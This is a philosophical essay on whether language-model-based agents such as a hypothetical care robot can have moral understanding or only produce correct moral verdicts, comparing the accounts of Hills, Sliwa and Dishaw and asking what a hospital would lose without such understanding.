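# Whether an artificial agent can understand morality or only judge correctly

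## Correct moral judgement and moral understanding

Moral understanding is a grasp of why an action is right or wrong, or of how some consideration bears on what to do. People can reach a correct moral judgement by luck, by habit or by taking someone's word for it, with little idea of what makes it correct. Philosophers drew this distinction between correct judgement and understanding with people in mind. It now raises a question about machines because companies build chatbots and software agents on large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained further to answer and act. Many people find the moral advice of these systems sensible, and some of the systems will soon make decisions on people's behalf. Researchers disagree about whether any of these systems understands the advice it gives.

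A case from Graff (2024), in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, shows how correct moral judgement differs from moral understanding. A healthcare robot reminds an elderly patient to take his medicine. He refuses, and the robot must decide whether to alert his family. Graff does not mention what the patient wants, so suppose that he asks the robot to tell nobody. For Graff, whether the robot should still alert them depends on whether the man seems capable of rational decisions and on his relationship with his family, who may be more or less overbearing.

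Two robots in that room could both stay silent for different reasons. The first has a long list of earlier cases, each with a verdict from a panel of nurses. It finds the most similar case, where the verdict was "do not alert", and stays silent. The second stays silent because the patient is lucid, the risk is his to take, and his sons often make his decisions for him. Both robots do the right thing and would give the same verdict to anyone who asked, so an observer would see no difference.

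In a variant of the case, the man woke up feverish and confused this morning, and his family is a daughter whom he phones every evening. He makes the same request in the same words. The reason to call her is now much stronger, and the second robot's answer changes because it was based on the facts that have changed. The first robot's answer changes only if its list contains a similar case and the matching procedure selects it, which might happen quite often with a long enough list. Even so, the robot has no grasp of why the confusion matters and the colour of the patient's pyjamas does not, beyond whatever pattern the old verdicts show. The confusion is a morally relevant feature, which is a fact about the case that bears on what ought to be done.

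### Eleanor and Mary

People can be in the first robot's position too. The philosopher Alison Hills gave the standard example in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Her friend Mary, who has thought hard about the subject, tells her that it is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. If Mary is right and Eleanor believes her, Eleanor has a correct judgement and the correct reason for it. But if someone asked Eleanor about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions, she would have to go back to Mary, who can work out the answer. Hills concludes that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

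Eleanor relied on moral testimony, meaning that someone else told her that an action is wrong. In most of life, people don't mind this sort of reliance. Curtis, in the introductory essay *Moral Testimony*, points out that "a colleague told me" is a good answer to why someone believes that it is raining. It seems inadequate as a final answer to why someone believes that eating meat is wrong, and most of us would ask for the reasons. Hills (2013), in a survey also titled *Moral Testimony*, explains the difference by treating understanding as a set of abilities, closer to knowing how to do something than to knowing a fact. Such abilities take practice, whereas a friend can pass on a fact in a sentence.

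Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, reads the case differently. She agrees that Mary is better placed than Eleanor but thinks that Mary simply knows more. Eleanor may have no idea how farmers keep and slaughter their animals, and so may not know what makes the farming cruel. This disagreement matters for machines, because a language model has been trained on more text about farming than Mary could read in a lifetime. If Eleanor only lacks facts, the model may well not share her problem, but if she lacks an ability, the model could have every fact about every farm and still be in her position.

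The parallel fails in one respect. Eleanor cannot answer the question about fish, but a current language model will reply at once, probably at some length and with a paragraph on whether fish feel pain.

### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) provides terms for the contrast between the two robots. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." The same article illustrates which considerations are relevant with the example of lying to one's spouse. The lie is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise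 party, and whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people will answer mathematical questions. It would get many sums right, but it would also reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, because it is designed to predict people's answers rather than the correct ones. They make the same criticism of Delphi, an earlier AI system that models common ethical intuitions. Such a system accurately reflects what people think about morality, so it is right only when they are.

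A good record does not show that a system is morally competent. Graff observes that a system might have done the right thing every time so far by luck, because its programming had nothing to do with morality but happened to agree with what morality required. A hospital wants to know how its robot would behave in situations that have not come up yet. The robot's competence is a better guide to that than its record, which is one reason Haas and colleagues want evaluators to look for competence. They also think the public needs evidence of it to know how far to trust these systems.

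Graff leaves open the possibility that a system could be competent in this sense, through some information-processing capacity, and understand nothing. Competence and understanding may not differ on a purely functional account, which defines a mental capacity by what it does, but they differ greatly on other accounts.

Competence also has two sides, which Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, calls analytical (being able to recognise and understand reasons) and practical (being disposed to act on them). A person can have one without the other. Some people know what they ought to do but would rather not do it, while others are bad at moral argument but behave well by instinct. Similarly, a care robot might write an excellent essay on patient autonomy and still phone the sons against the patient's wishes.

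### How a language model learns to explain itself

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first, pretraining, starts with a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). At every step the network outputs what Haas and colleagues describe as "a vector representing a probability distribution over next tokens", meaning a probability for each possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's numbers so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. After a vast number of these corrections, the network continues text very well but is not yet much use as an assistant. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train it on examples of requests with suitable replies. The third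 stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. Haas and colleagues write that this text "putatively" represents the steps that led to the answer.

Language models learn from explanations throughout their training. The pretraining text includes advice columns, court judgments, philosophy textbooks and years of online moral argument, and human raters favour answers that strike them as reasonable. This training would produce good explanations whether or not the model had anything like a grasp of the reasons. Asking "why?" caught Eleanor out, but it is much less telling here, because a language model has learned from other people's explanations and not just from a list of verdicts. Haas and colleagues use the term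 "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from a learned imitation of it.

The way a machine learned is not enough to show that it lacks moral understanding. A system can predict the next step of a careful argument more easily if it has learned what the argument depends on. Lazar thinks models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding from next-token prediction, just as they acquire a lot of other knowledge, though he finds this puzzling because the same text is full of bad moral reasoning. People also get much of their early morality from what others tell them, and many end up more like Mary than like Eleanor.

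### From hand-written rules to language models

The question is older than language models. Machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how artificial systems could make moral decisions, took shape in the 2000s. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, describes an influential classification by James Moor, who in 2006 sorted ethical agents into four kinds. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, like a digital watch that helps its owner get to an appointment on time. An implicit ethical agent embodies its makers' values, like a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent identifies morally relevant information and bases decisions on it, somewhat as a chess program does with the pieces on the board. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and so far only human beings qualify. Moor advised the field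 to aim for explicit agents, which seemed interesting enough and achievable.

Builders tried two approaches to giving machines moral judgement. The first was to program moral rules explicitly. Graff gives the example of a rule that the care robot alert the family whenever the patient refuses a medicine and going without it would raise the risk of lethal disease. More ambitious proposals, which Lazar remembers as "obviously ludicrous", would have translated Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language. (The imperative tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.) The second approach was to have a system learn from examples. In 2006, Guarini trained a neural network on 60 college students' moral intuitions about a set of cases, and the network judged new cases with some accuracy. Graff argues that neither approach leads to full moral competence.

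When Lazar began a funded project on AI and moral skill in 2019, he found AI systems so bad that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach. By his account, the idea seemed fanciful until about mid-2022, and it stopped seeming so for reasons that few people in machine ethics had anticipated. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall the common belief that a machine would need a hand-coded moral theory, values inferred from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. Instead, general-purpose pretraining, instruction tuning and human feedback turned out to be enough for at least a certain kind and degree of moral reasoning.

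Critics of the older systems could point to terrible answers. By the mid-2020s, as May told the UAB Reporter, studies were finding that many ordinary people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*, and sceptics began to ask where such good answers came from. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar joined Haas and colleagues in arguing that acceptable outputs are not enough to judge by. Models still give bad answers, and researchers still find that models change their judgement over details that should not matter, but the harder dispute is about the good answers. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he allows that future ones might. Lazar, who co-wrote both the sceptical and the optimistic papers, thinks that today's models probably reason about morality better than the median human. The two disagree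 less than it seems, because Lazar's judgement rests mostly on the quality of the models' reasoning, while May's doubt concerns what produces it.

### Blame, and being wronged

Two other questions are often confused with this one. The first is whether an artificial system can deserve blame. Suppose the robot phones the sons, and they move their father into a home he never wanted to enter. Somebody may well be at fault, perhaps the hospital or the manufacturer. Blaming the robot would make sense only if it were something like Moor's full ethical agent, and Graff reports widespread agreement that AI systems lack something that full moral agency requires. Philosophers have different accounts of what is missing, including intentions, sentience and the capacity to set one's own rules. Even if all of this is true, we can still ask whether the robot understood why it should have stayed silent.

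The second is whether an artificial system can be the victim of a wrong. Lazar separates moral patients, whose interests count for something, from persons, who have rights against others and can be wronged by them. He writes that shrimp might be moral patients but are definitely not persons. Being a moral patient takes no moral understanding. A newborn does not yet have the capacity for it, as Sliwa notes, but its interests count. Lazar holds that almost any plausible view of personhood, by contrast, requires some competence with reasons. Proof that a system understood morality would therefore remove one obstacle to calling it a person, but not the others.

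### Judging a claim of understanding

Suppose a hospital is considering buying the care robot, which its maker advertises as understanding medical ethics. The hospital has to decide whether to believe that claim.

Anyone deciding whether a robot understands morality first needs a standard. The standard might require the robot to explain its verdicts and extend them to new cases. It might require only that the robot reliably know right from wrong, or also that it base its decisions on the morally relevant facts. A machine could meet one of these standards and fail another. How much to demand also depends on what is lost when a correct judgement comes without understanding, which may be very little if a nurse reviews every decision and a great deal if the robot works alone at night.

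The robot may be incapable of moral understanding, however well it behaves. If moral understanding requires consciousness or emotion, good behaviour on the ward cannot by itself establish it. An agent with only rules or examples to go on may be unable to acquire practical wisdom, the developed ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well in it. Practical wisdom may also require a life in which time passes and there is something to lose.

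If the claim passes that stage, it is worth testing. The buyer then has to find cases that a good imitation would get wrong and weigh the existing research results. Next, the buyer has to check whether the reasons the robot gives are the ones that produce its verdicts, and whether it acts on them once it can telephone the family. Only then can the buyer judge the brochure's claim, and the answer need not be a plain yes or no, since the robot might deserve trust when someone refuses a tablet but none in a family quarrel.

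## Three accounts of moral understanding and what each asks of a machine

Before the hospital can test its robot, it must decide what counts as moral understanding. Recent philosophers have given at least three answers. Alison Hills takes moral understanding to be a set of abilities to reason about right and wrong. Paulina Sliwa takes it to be knowledge, as long as there is enough of it. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, argues that accounts like these leave out something central, which is understanding how a fact bears on what to do. All three philosophers had people in mind, but when applied to a care robot, their accounts can lead to opposite verdicts on the same machine.

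### Understanding as skill in moral reasoning

Hills's subject is explanatory understanding, which means understanding why a moral claim is true. Suppose that Mary was right to tell Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Hills lists six abilities that go with understanding why such a claim is true. In Mary's case they come to this:

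1. She can follow someone else's explanation of why eating meat is wrong.
2. She can explain why it is wrong in her own words.
3. From the information that farming is cruel, she can conclude that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong.
4. From similar but different information, such as how a fish farm treats its fish, she can draw the right conclusion about that case.
5. If someone tells her only that eating meat is wrong, she can supply the right explanation.
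6. If someone tells her only the verdict in the similar case, she can supply the right explanation there too.

Hills thinks that each of the six abilities is necessary. She suspects that together they are enough, provided that the claim is true and the reason is the real one, though she is open to adding more abilities. Someone who has them must be able to reason from the facts to a verdict and from a verdict back to the facts. Someone with a good memory could manage much of the list but not items 4 and 6. For example, someone who had learned Mary's speech by heart could recite it at dinner and still not know what to conclude about the fish. The abilities also come in degrees, which fits the ordinary thought that one person understands a wrong better than another.

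Hills also claims that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. One of her two examples is Eleanor, who knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. In the other, you understand without knowing. Your school receives a batch of extremely inaccurate history textbooks, and the only accurate copy happens to land on your desk. You read in it that Stalin was responsible for the deaths of millions of people, and you conclude that he was evil. On a common view of knowledge, you don't know about the deaths, because you would have believed any of the other copies just as readily. So you don't know why Stalin was evil either. But Hills argues that you do understand why. You think he was evil because he killed millions, which is correct, and you could reason the same way about similar cases.

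If Hills is right about the textbook, a system's understanding depends less on where it got its information than on what it can do with it. A language model learns from both careful and careless writing, so on some subjects it may have the right answer only because its training data happened to include an accurate page. Such luck would cast doubt on whether the model knows the answer, but not on whether it understands the subject.

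Sliwa rejects the argument. She separates the capacity for moral understanding from particular achievements of it, just as having colour vision differs from seeing that this apple is red. A person can use a capacity properly and form a true belief, yet still not achieve anything. For example, a woman looks at a box made to look like a red apple and believes that there is a red apple in front of her. The box happens to contain a real red apple. Her eyes work and her belief is true, but she does not see an apple. Similarly, the pupil with the lucky textbook shows a good capacity for moral understanding but does not, in this case, understand why Stalin was evil. Those of us inclined to say that the pupil understands are responding to the capacity.

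The way people talk also seems to favour Sliwa. "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Hills later replied in *Understanding Why* (2016) that such a sentence is merely unusual. Sliwa answers that unusual sentences don't generally sound wrong, and gives the example of one about the queen wearing a hat made of pickles. She also cites experiments by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found no evidence that people credit someone with understanding more readily than with knowledge when luck plays a part. All this is a problem for Hills if she means to describe the ordinary notion of understanding, but less of one for a hospital, which may care about the six abilities whatever they are called.

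### Understanding as enough knowledge

On Sliwa's account, a person understands why a moral claim is true if and only if she knows enough about why it is true. Sliwa measures this knowledge by how finely the person can distinguish the ways things might be, and which of them she can rule out. Sliwa does not count facts, because it is unclear whether someone who hears that it was a dark and stormy night learns one fact or three. Mary can distinguish between crowded stalls, an unsuitable diet, the separation of animals from their young, and terror on the way to slaughter, and she knows which of these actually happen. Eleanor knows only that something of this kind happens.

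How much knowledge is enough for understanding depends on the context. A drawer with a little dust in it counts as empty beside a drawer full of junk, but not beside a vacuum chamber. Likewise, Sliwa would say at a dinner with philosophers that she understands why smoking causes lung cancer, but would hesitate at a convention of lung specialists. Comparing Eleanor with Mary raises the standard for understanding, which is why it sounds natural to say that Eleanor knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand why. Similarly, a brochure's claim that a robot "understands medical ethics" could be true when the robot is compared with a new volunteer and false when it is compared with the senior nurse.

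Sliwa thinks people can understand why something is wrong without working out the answer for themselves, and uses two cases to show it. In one, Yasmin has joined a group of animal rights activists who have researched farming in depth. Her own belief that eating meat is wrong comes from part of a documentary she heard while driving. She remembers that it described farming as cruel, but the details are hazy. Although Yasmin drew the conclusion herself, Sliwa would not say that she understands why eating meat is wrong, because she knows too little about it.

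Samir has the opposite problem. He has just met his best friend's new boyfriend and has a bad feeling about him. His friend is infatuated and will certainly ask what he thinks. Samir sees everything that matters, including his friend's well-being, the honesty their friendship depends on, and the risk of hurting his friend and damaging the friendship. He doesn't know how to weigh these considerations, so he asks someone whose judgement he trusts, who rightly tells him that the reasons for honesty outweigh the others. Sliwa holds that Samir now understands why he should tell the truth, even though someone else weighed the reasons for him.

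Yasmin is a convincing case, Samir less so. He lacked only a sense of how much each consideration weighed, and his adviser gave him that as a finished result. If another doubtful boyfriend turns up next year, when the friendship is shakier, Samir may have to ask again. That would put him in Eleanor's position, at least with respect to weighing. He clearly understands a good deal about his situation, but it is less clear whether he understands why honesty outweighs the other considerations. Hills's fourth ability seems a fair test of that.

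The philosopher Stephen Grimm, whom Sliwa quotes, raises a more general objection. Someone can accept many statements about a subject on trust without understanding it. A student might accept the key to a mathematical proof and every further step on trust, and still not see why the theorem follows. If understanding were just more knowledge, being told enough should produce it. The objection has particular force for language models, because in pretraining they are told an enormous number of things.

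Sliwa replies that telling people things conveys less than it seems to, because we can accept that a sentence is true without fully knowing what it means. She imagines a doctor telling two people that their friend died of small cell carcinoma. One is also a doctor and can now rule out several other kinds of lung cancer. The other has never heard of those kinds, so she learns less from the same words and can rule out only causes such as a heart attack or a car crash. The student who nodded at every step of the proof may likewise know much less than the teacher. Telling can still produce understanding in a listener with the right background, and Sliwa thinks Eleanor could gain it through many conversations with Mary over several weeks.

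This is a good reply, but it brings Sliwa closer to Hills than she may want to be. If knowing more means telling more possibilities apart, then a person who knows enough can usually answer the question about fish. Hills and Sliwa would then disagree only about whether understanding consists in the abilities, as Hills thinks, or whether people have the abilities because of what they know, as Sliwa thinks. An examiner who sees only a candidate's answers could not tell which view is right.

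The two accounts differ much more clearly over people who judge well but cannot explain their judgments. Sliwa defines the general capacity for moral understanding as the ability to acquire moral knowledge. She compares it to perfect pitch, the ability to recognize a note on hearing it. People can acquire moral knowledge through reasoning, but also through perception, imagination and emotion. First-hand experience can sharpen these last three, as watching an execution did for George Orwell. So an agent who reasons poorly may still have a high capacity for moral understanding.

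Sliwa gives the example of Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. In any situation she meets, Julie does the right thing because it seems right to her, and it seems right to her because she is responding to the morally relevant features. But she is not very good at abstract cases, and when asked for a reason, she may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do. Julie lacks moral understanding by Hills's standard, which seems to count against the standard.

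One defence of Hills is that we want people with moral understanding to be able to advise us, and a shrug like Julie's doesn't help anyone. Sliwa answers that Julie could advise us very well. If you were dreading a family reunion because of a quarrelsome relative, Julie might ask how the fights usually start and who else will be there. Her questions could draw your attention to things you had overlooked, so that you would know what to do and why without her explaining anything. Her friends can also learn by watching her or imagining what she would do.

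Julie has limits. In *Stupid Goodness*, Garrett Cullity argues that responding to reasons without being able to put them into words is an important moral phenomenon, but a limited one. Sliwa agrees that nobody could answer some questions, such as how many refugees a community should accept, without careful reflection. She also describes Julie's opposite, philosophers who reason superbly about fairness but miss the inequality right in front of them. For Sliwa, giving good explanations can be excellent evidence of moral understanding, but moral understanding doesn't consist in giving them. Graff likewise treats citing suitable reasons as a sign of moral understanding, though a weaker one in a language model than in a person.

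### Understanding how a fact bears on what to do

Hills and Sliwa both discuss what it takes to understand why a moral claim is true. Dishaw describes a hedge fund manager who has this understanding but still lacks something basic. The manager is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need and raising the price for a huge profit. He accepts that this would be wrong, and he knows why. He could not justify it to the people who would no longer be able to afford the medicine, because they could reasonably reject any principle that let him profit at the expense of their health. But he questions whether he has to justify it. He believes he should do whatever makes the most money, so he buys the rights and raises the price.

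The manager could have the abilities on Hills's list. Dishaw suggests imagining that the manager can explain the wrong in his own words and can judge correctly whether, and why, raising the price would still be wrong in a wide range of slightly different scenarios. He could presumably satisfy Sliwa's account too, since nothing prevents him from knowing as much about the patients as Mary knows about farm animals. He fails to see, however, that the wrongness of his plan is a reason not to carry it out. Dishaw concludes that moral understanding must include a grasp of how facts count for or against doing things, which he calls normative understanding.

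He does not offer a full definition, but he gives some conditions. The fact must be true, and the person must be aware of it, think of it as something that matters, and be disposed to use it correctly when deliberating. Suppose you are lying in bed on a Sunday morning, wondering whether to go jogging, when the sound of a removal van reminds you that you promised to help a friend move. You stop thinking about jogging and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture. You may never ask yourself whether to keep the promise. The way your thoughts turn to keeping it shows that you understand how it bears on your morning.

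Dishaw thinks that the manager's motives and his moral understanding are both bad. An obvious objection is that the manager understands everything and simply doesn't care, so his problem is only one of motivation. Dishaw responds by describing a different manager, who realises that raising the price would be wrong, concludes that he should not do it, and does it anyway because he can't resist the money. This man's failing is purely one of motivation. The original manager never concludes that he should not raise the price. He has a false belief about what he should do because he ignored a weighty reason.

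The reply succeeds if wrongness gives everyone a strong reason, as Dishaw assumes. A philosopher who thinks that moral reasons bind only people who already care about morality could say that the manager has made no mistake. A hospital doesn't need to settle that dispute. It wants a robot that counts the wrongness of an action as a reason against doing it, and the manager's case shows that skill in explaining wrongness does not guarantee this.

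Another way to defend Hills is to deny that the manager understands why raising the price is wrong. If he doesn't see that wrongness is a reason against acting, perhaps he doesn't know what wrongness is, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this sets too high a standard for understanding. Noor believes that the word "bachelor" covers unmarried men and also men who haven't spoken to their wives for over a month. She is wrong about what a bachelor is, but she can still understand why her brother is one, because she understands why this bad-tempered, selfish man, who plays video games all day, is unmarried. Her mistake plays no part in that explanation. Similarly, raising the price is wrong because of what it does to the patients. The fact that its wrongness is a reason against it doesn't help to make it wrong, so the manager can miss that fact and still have the explanation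 right.

Dishaw also gives the opposite case, in which someone understands a good deal but gets the answer wrong. Anna is a journalist who is about to leave for a dangerous region. If she tells her parents where she is going, they will lie awake worrying, but she can't keep it from them without lying. After careful thought, she decides that lying is right. Suppose she is mistaken and ought to tell them the truth. Nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so Anna does not understand why lying is right. Nor does she understand why telling the truth is right, since she doesn't believe that it is. But it would be harsh to say that she has no moral understanding of her situation, because she correctly counts her parents' worry as a reason to lie and the dishonesty as a reason not to.

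Defenders of explanatory understanding can say that Anna does understand why lying to her parents is wrong to some extent. Dishaw answers with the story of a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, and calls the student Pierre. During the German occupation of France, Pierre is torn between joining the Resistance and staying with his mother, who is already grieving for his brother. Suppose that he ought to stay but decides to join. Suppose also that, while deciding, he comes to believe that he would be a bad son if he left and that it would be dishonourable to stay, and that both beliefs are false because he is too hard on himself. Then Pierre has no true moral belief about his situation to explain, but he still sees that his mother's need and his compatriots' sacrifice both matter to what he should do.

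Dishaw admits that the most extreme version of Pierre, who has no partial moral beliefs at all, is somewhat artificial. This makes Pierre a less persuasive example than Anna, who makes a mistake that thoughtful people often make. Sliwa could say that Anna has the capacity for moral understanding and that it failed on this occasion, but that reply would leave out how much she got right at the time.

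Dishaw rejects the idea that normative understanding is just explanatory understanding, because people often grasp how a promise bears on what to do without understanding why the promise is a reason. Philosophers disagree about why promises give us reasons. Some appeal to what a person could rationally will everyone to do, others to the good results of a rule that people keep their promises. You can understand perfectly well that you have to get up and help your friend without having a view on this. Some reasons may have no further explanation. Dishaw doesn't deny that explanatory understanding is a kind of moral understanding, but he thinks that no amount of it makes up for a lack of normative understanding, and the example of the hedge fund manager supports this.

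### The care robot on each account

A robot's maker could meet one of these standards and miss another without any trick, because the requirements differ in kind.

| | Hills | Sliwa | Dishaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent understands | Why a moral claim is true | Why a moral claim is true | How a fact counts for or against an action |
| What this takes | The six reasoning abilities | Enough knowledge of why the claim is true | At least awareness of the fact, a sense that it matters, and a disposition to use it correctly in deciding |
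| Must the agent be able to explain? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the agent be right about the facts by luck? | Yes | No | Left open |
| Must the reason count when the agent decides? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the agent understand and reach the wrong verdict? | Not why that verdict is right | Not on that occasion, though it may have the capacity | Yes, in part |

In the earlier example, a lucid patient with domineering sons has refused his medicine and wants nobody told. We will assume that the robot ought to stay silent.

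A robot could meet Hills's standard and still fail Dishaw's. In one such case, a nurse asks a robot whether it would be wrong to phone a patient's sons. The robot says yes and cites the patient's lucidity, his right to take the risk and his sons' habit of taking over. When she changes the case to a feverish, confused man with a devoted daughter, the robot changes its answer and gives the right reason. When she gives it only a verdict, it suggests facts that would justify it. If these answers come from real abilities, the robot meets Hills's standard. But when it plans what to do, its only aim is that no patient should miss a dose. It treats the wrongness of the call as something to record, not as a reason against calling, so it concludes that it should phone the sons and does so. This is the hedge fund manager's mistake, and because the robot makes it, it fails Dishaw's standard.

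Sliwa's verdict on the talking robot depends on how its makers built it. The robot may know a great deal about why the call is wrong, and the manager's example suggests that an agent can ignore such knowledge without losing it. But Sliwa also says that knowledge must be available to guide an agent's actions, and the manager could have used his. If the robot's engineers built it so that nothing from its conversations can reach its planning, it would be more accurate to say that part of the robot knows why the call is wrong than that the whole robot does.

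Suppose instead that the robot concludes in its planning that it should not phone, but an old rule elsewhere in the software makes the call anyway. Though the patient is no better off, this robot resembles the second manager, who knew what he should do and gave in to the money, so Dishaw's account gives no reason to deny that it understood. The hospital would still have good reason to send it back, because it doesn't act on its understanding. The two robots' faults need different repairs, but someone who saw only the phone call could not tell them apart.

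Imagine a robot that can hardly talk and can only remind a patient to take a tablet or place a call. Its makers trained it on a huge range of situations, and it has become very good at handling them. It stays silent for the lucid man, phones the confused one's daughter, ignores the pyjamas, and copes with combinations of facts that were not in its training. This robot is something like Julie. It fails Hills's standard because it cannot explain anything in its own words or give a reason for a verdict. It may well pass Sliwa's, since it reliably gets the answer right by responding to the facts that make it right.

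The "may" is needed because the claim rests on a large assumption. Sliwa treats knowledge as a mental state to which the agent has some first-person access, and a critic could deny that any robot has such a state, or could insist that grasping a reason requires feeling. Dishaw's standard raises a similar doubt. He requires the agent to think of the fact as something that matters, though not to give explanations, and a machine might react to a patient's confusion without thinking of it that way, as a thermostat reacts to the cold. Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith are more hopeful in an abstract for the Utrecht University workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026). They argue that it can sometimes be right to explain an AI system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons, and that such explanations can truly describe what drives the outputs. If so, the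 near-silent robot could perhaps meet both Dishaw's standard and Sliwa's.

The robot that looks up the nearest case in a list of nurses' verdicts is harder to defend. It clearly fails Hills's standard. It also fails Sliwa's, even though the nurses are reliable and it always follows them. Sliwa discusses a similar case, Sara, who has very poor moral judgement and willingly defers to good advisers. Sliwa argues that a person can gain moral knowledge by deferring only if she can recognise a good adviser, which means recognising kindness, good sense and sincerity. Otherwise she is right by luck, like the pupil with the accurate textbook. The robot would follow a careless panel as faithfully as a wise one, so it lacks moral knowledge on this account. It fails Dishaw's standard too, because it uses the patient's lucidity only as a feature to match.

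Hills's and Sliwa's accounts can disagree about a much better machine when its belief is true by luck. Suppose that a fault has scrambled nearly every patient record on the ward, but this man's record happens to have survived. The talking robot, now with its planning repaired, reads there that a doctor found him lucid an hour ago. It stays silent for that reason and can explain why. Hills's argument implies that the robot understands why it should stay silent. Sliwa's implies that it doesn't, because the robot was too lucky in finding an accurate record to know that the man is lucid, although its capacity for moral understanding is intact. The fault lies in the database, so it would be odd to blame the robot's ethics.

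In a harder version of the case, the man is lucid and has asked for silence, but he may die tonight without the tablet, and the relative is the daughter he trusts. Suppose silence is still right, but only narrowly. A robot seriously weighs his wishes against the danger and phones her. On Hills's and Sliwa's accounts, it can't understand why phoning is right, because phoning isn't right. Dishaw's account allows that it understands much of the situation, as Anna did. A buyer who marks only the verdicts would therefore give this robot the same score as one that always phones the family.

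The hospital can choose its standard by the robot's job, without settling which philosopher is right about the word "understanding". If the robot only advises nurses, the abilities on Hills's list matter a great deal, because a nurse can check the robot's reasons but not an unexplained answer. If it makes decisions by itself at night, the hospital cannot give up Dishaw's requirement. A robot that does both jobs needs both kinds of understanding, and the hospital should ask its maker for separate evidence of each.

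## What is lost when a correct judgement is not understood

A hospital that only wants the right families phoned may not need a robot that understands anything. Its wards already depend on alarms and infusion pumps that understand nothing, and people accept this. Before paying for understanding, the hospital should ask what benefits it would bring. Philosophers credit understanding with at least four: reliable judgement in new cases, the ability to justify oneself to the people affected, moral worth and good character. Moral worth is the credit an agent deserves for a right action, which depends on why the agent did it. A machine might supply some of these benefits without understanding, and the hospital might have no use for others.

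### New cases and awkward questions

Hills puts reliability first among the reasons to value moral understanding. She thinks it enables people to judge correctly in other circumstances, whereas a bare verdict covers only one. In Sliwa's example, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake but is wearing an expensive new suit. He can't decide what to do, so he phones a friend he trusts, who tells him to save the child, and he does. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd describes the worry that this leaves Sam no better prepared for next time, when the person in the water might be a short adult or the suit might be old.

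Machines can be reliable without understanding, within limits. John Danaher, in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), describes three kinds of mistake a machine might make. It might get the facts wrong, get the facts right but misjudge what morality requires, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance by acting too late. A robot with no understanding could still read a chart more accurately than a tired nurse and act more promptly. Patients would be safer with the robot if most of the harm on a ward comes from misread charts and late phone calls.

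Misjudging what morality requires is harder to guard against. Testing can show that a robot avoids such mistakes in a set of cases, and for a narrow job that set may include nearly everything that comes up. A robot that deals with families has a much wider job, and no set of tests could cover every combination of facts it will meet. The hospital therefore has reason to want that robot to have moral competence as well as a good record.

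Understanding is also supposed to help people justify themselves. Suppose the robot has kept a lucid man's secret, and in the morning his daughter asks why nobody phoned her. The ward manager can tell her that her father was thinking clearly and asked them not to. That is a good justification even if the robot didn't understand it. So the hospital needs a record of the facts and someone who understands them, who need not be the robot. But if the robot stayed silent because the case resembled number 212 on its list, the manager has explained why silence was right, not why the robot was silent. The arrangement also fails if the daughter phones at midnight and only the robot is there to answer.

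Some philosophers think the people affected by a decision are owed more than a good justification afterwards. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that machines cannot understand the value of human life, and that an army that uses them to kill therefore disrespects the soldiers it targets. A missed phone call is less serious than a killing, but a family might feel something similar about it, and want whoever made the decision to have understood what it meant for them. It's hard to say how much that feeling should count against a robot that makes fewer mistakes.

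### Moral worth

Immanuel Kant gave a famous example of a right action that earns no credit in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price because honesty is good for business. His action is right, but for Kant it would have moral worth only if he had done it from duty. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that he should. His motives may be good, but he didn't choose the action for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks it has no moral worth either.

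In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly gives the credit to people who respond to what makes an act right, even if they misjudge it. Her best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong, because everyone has taught him that it amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. On the river, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and he finds that he can't turn him in. Jim's humanity moves Huck and also makes helping Jim right, so on Arpaly's view Huck deserves credit despite his mistaken moral judgement.

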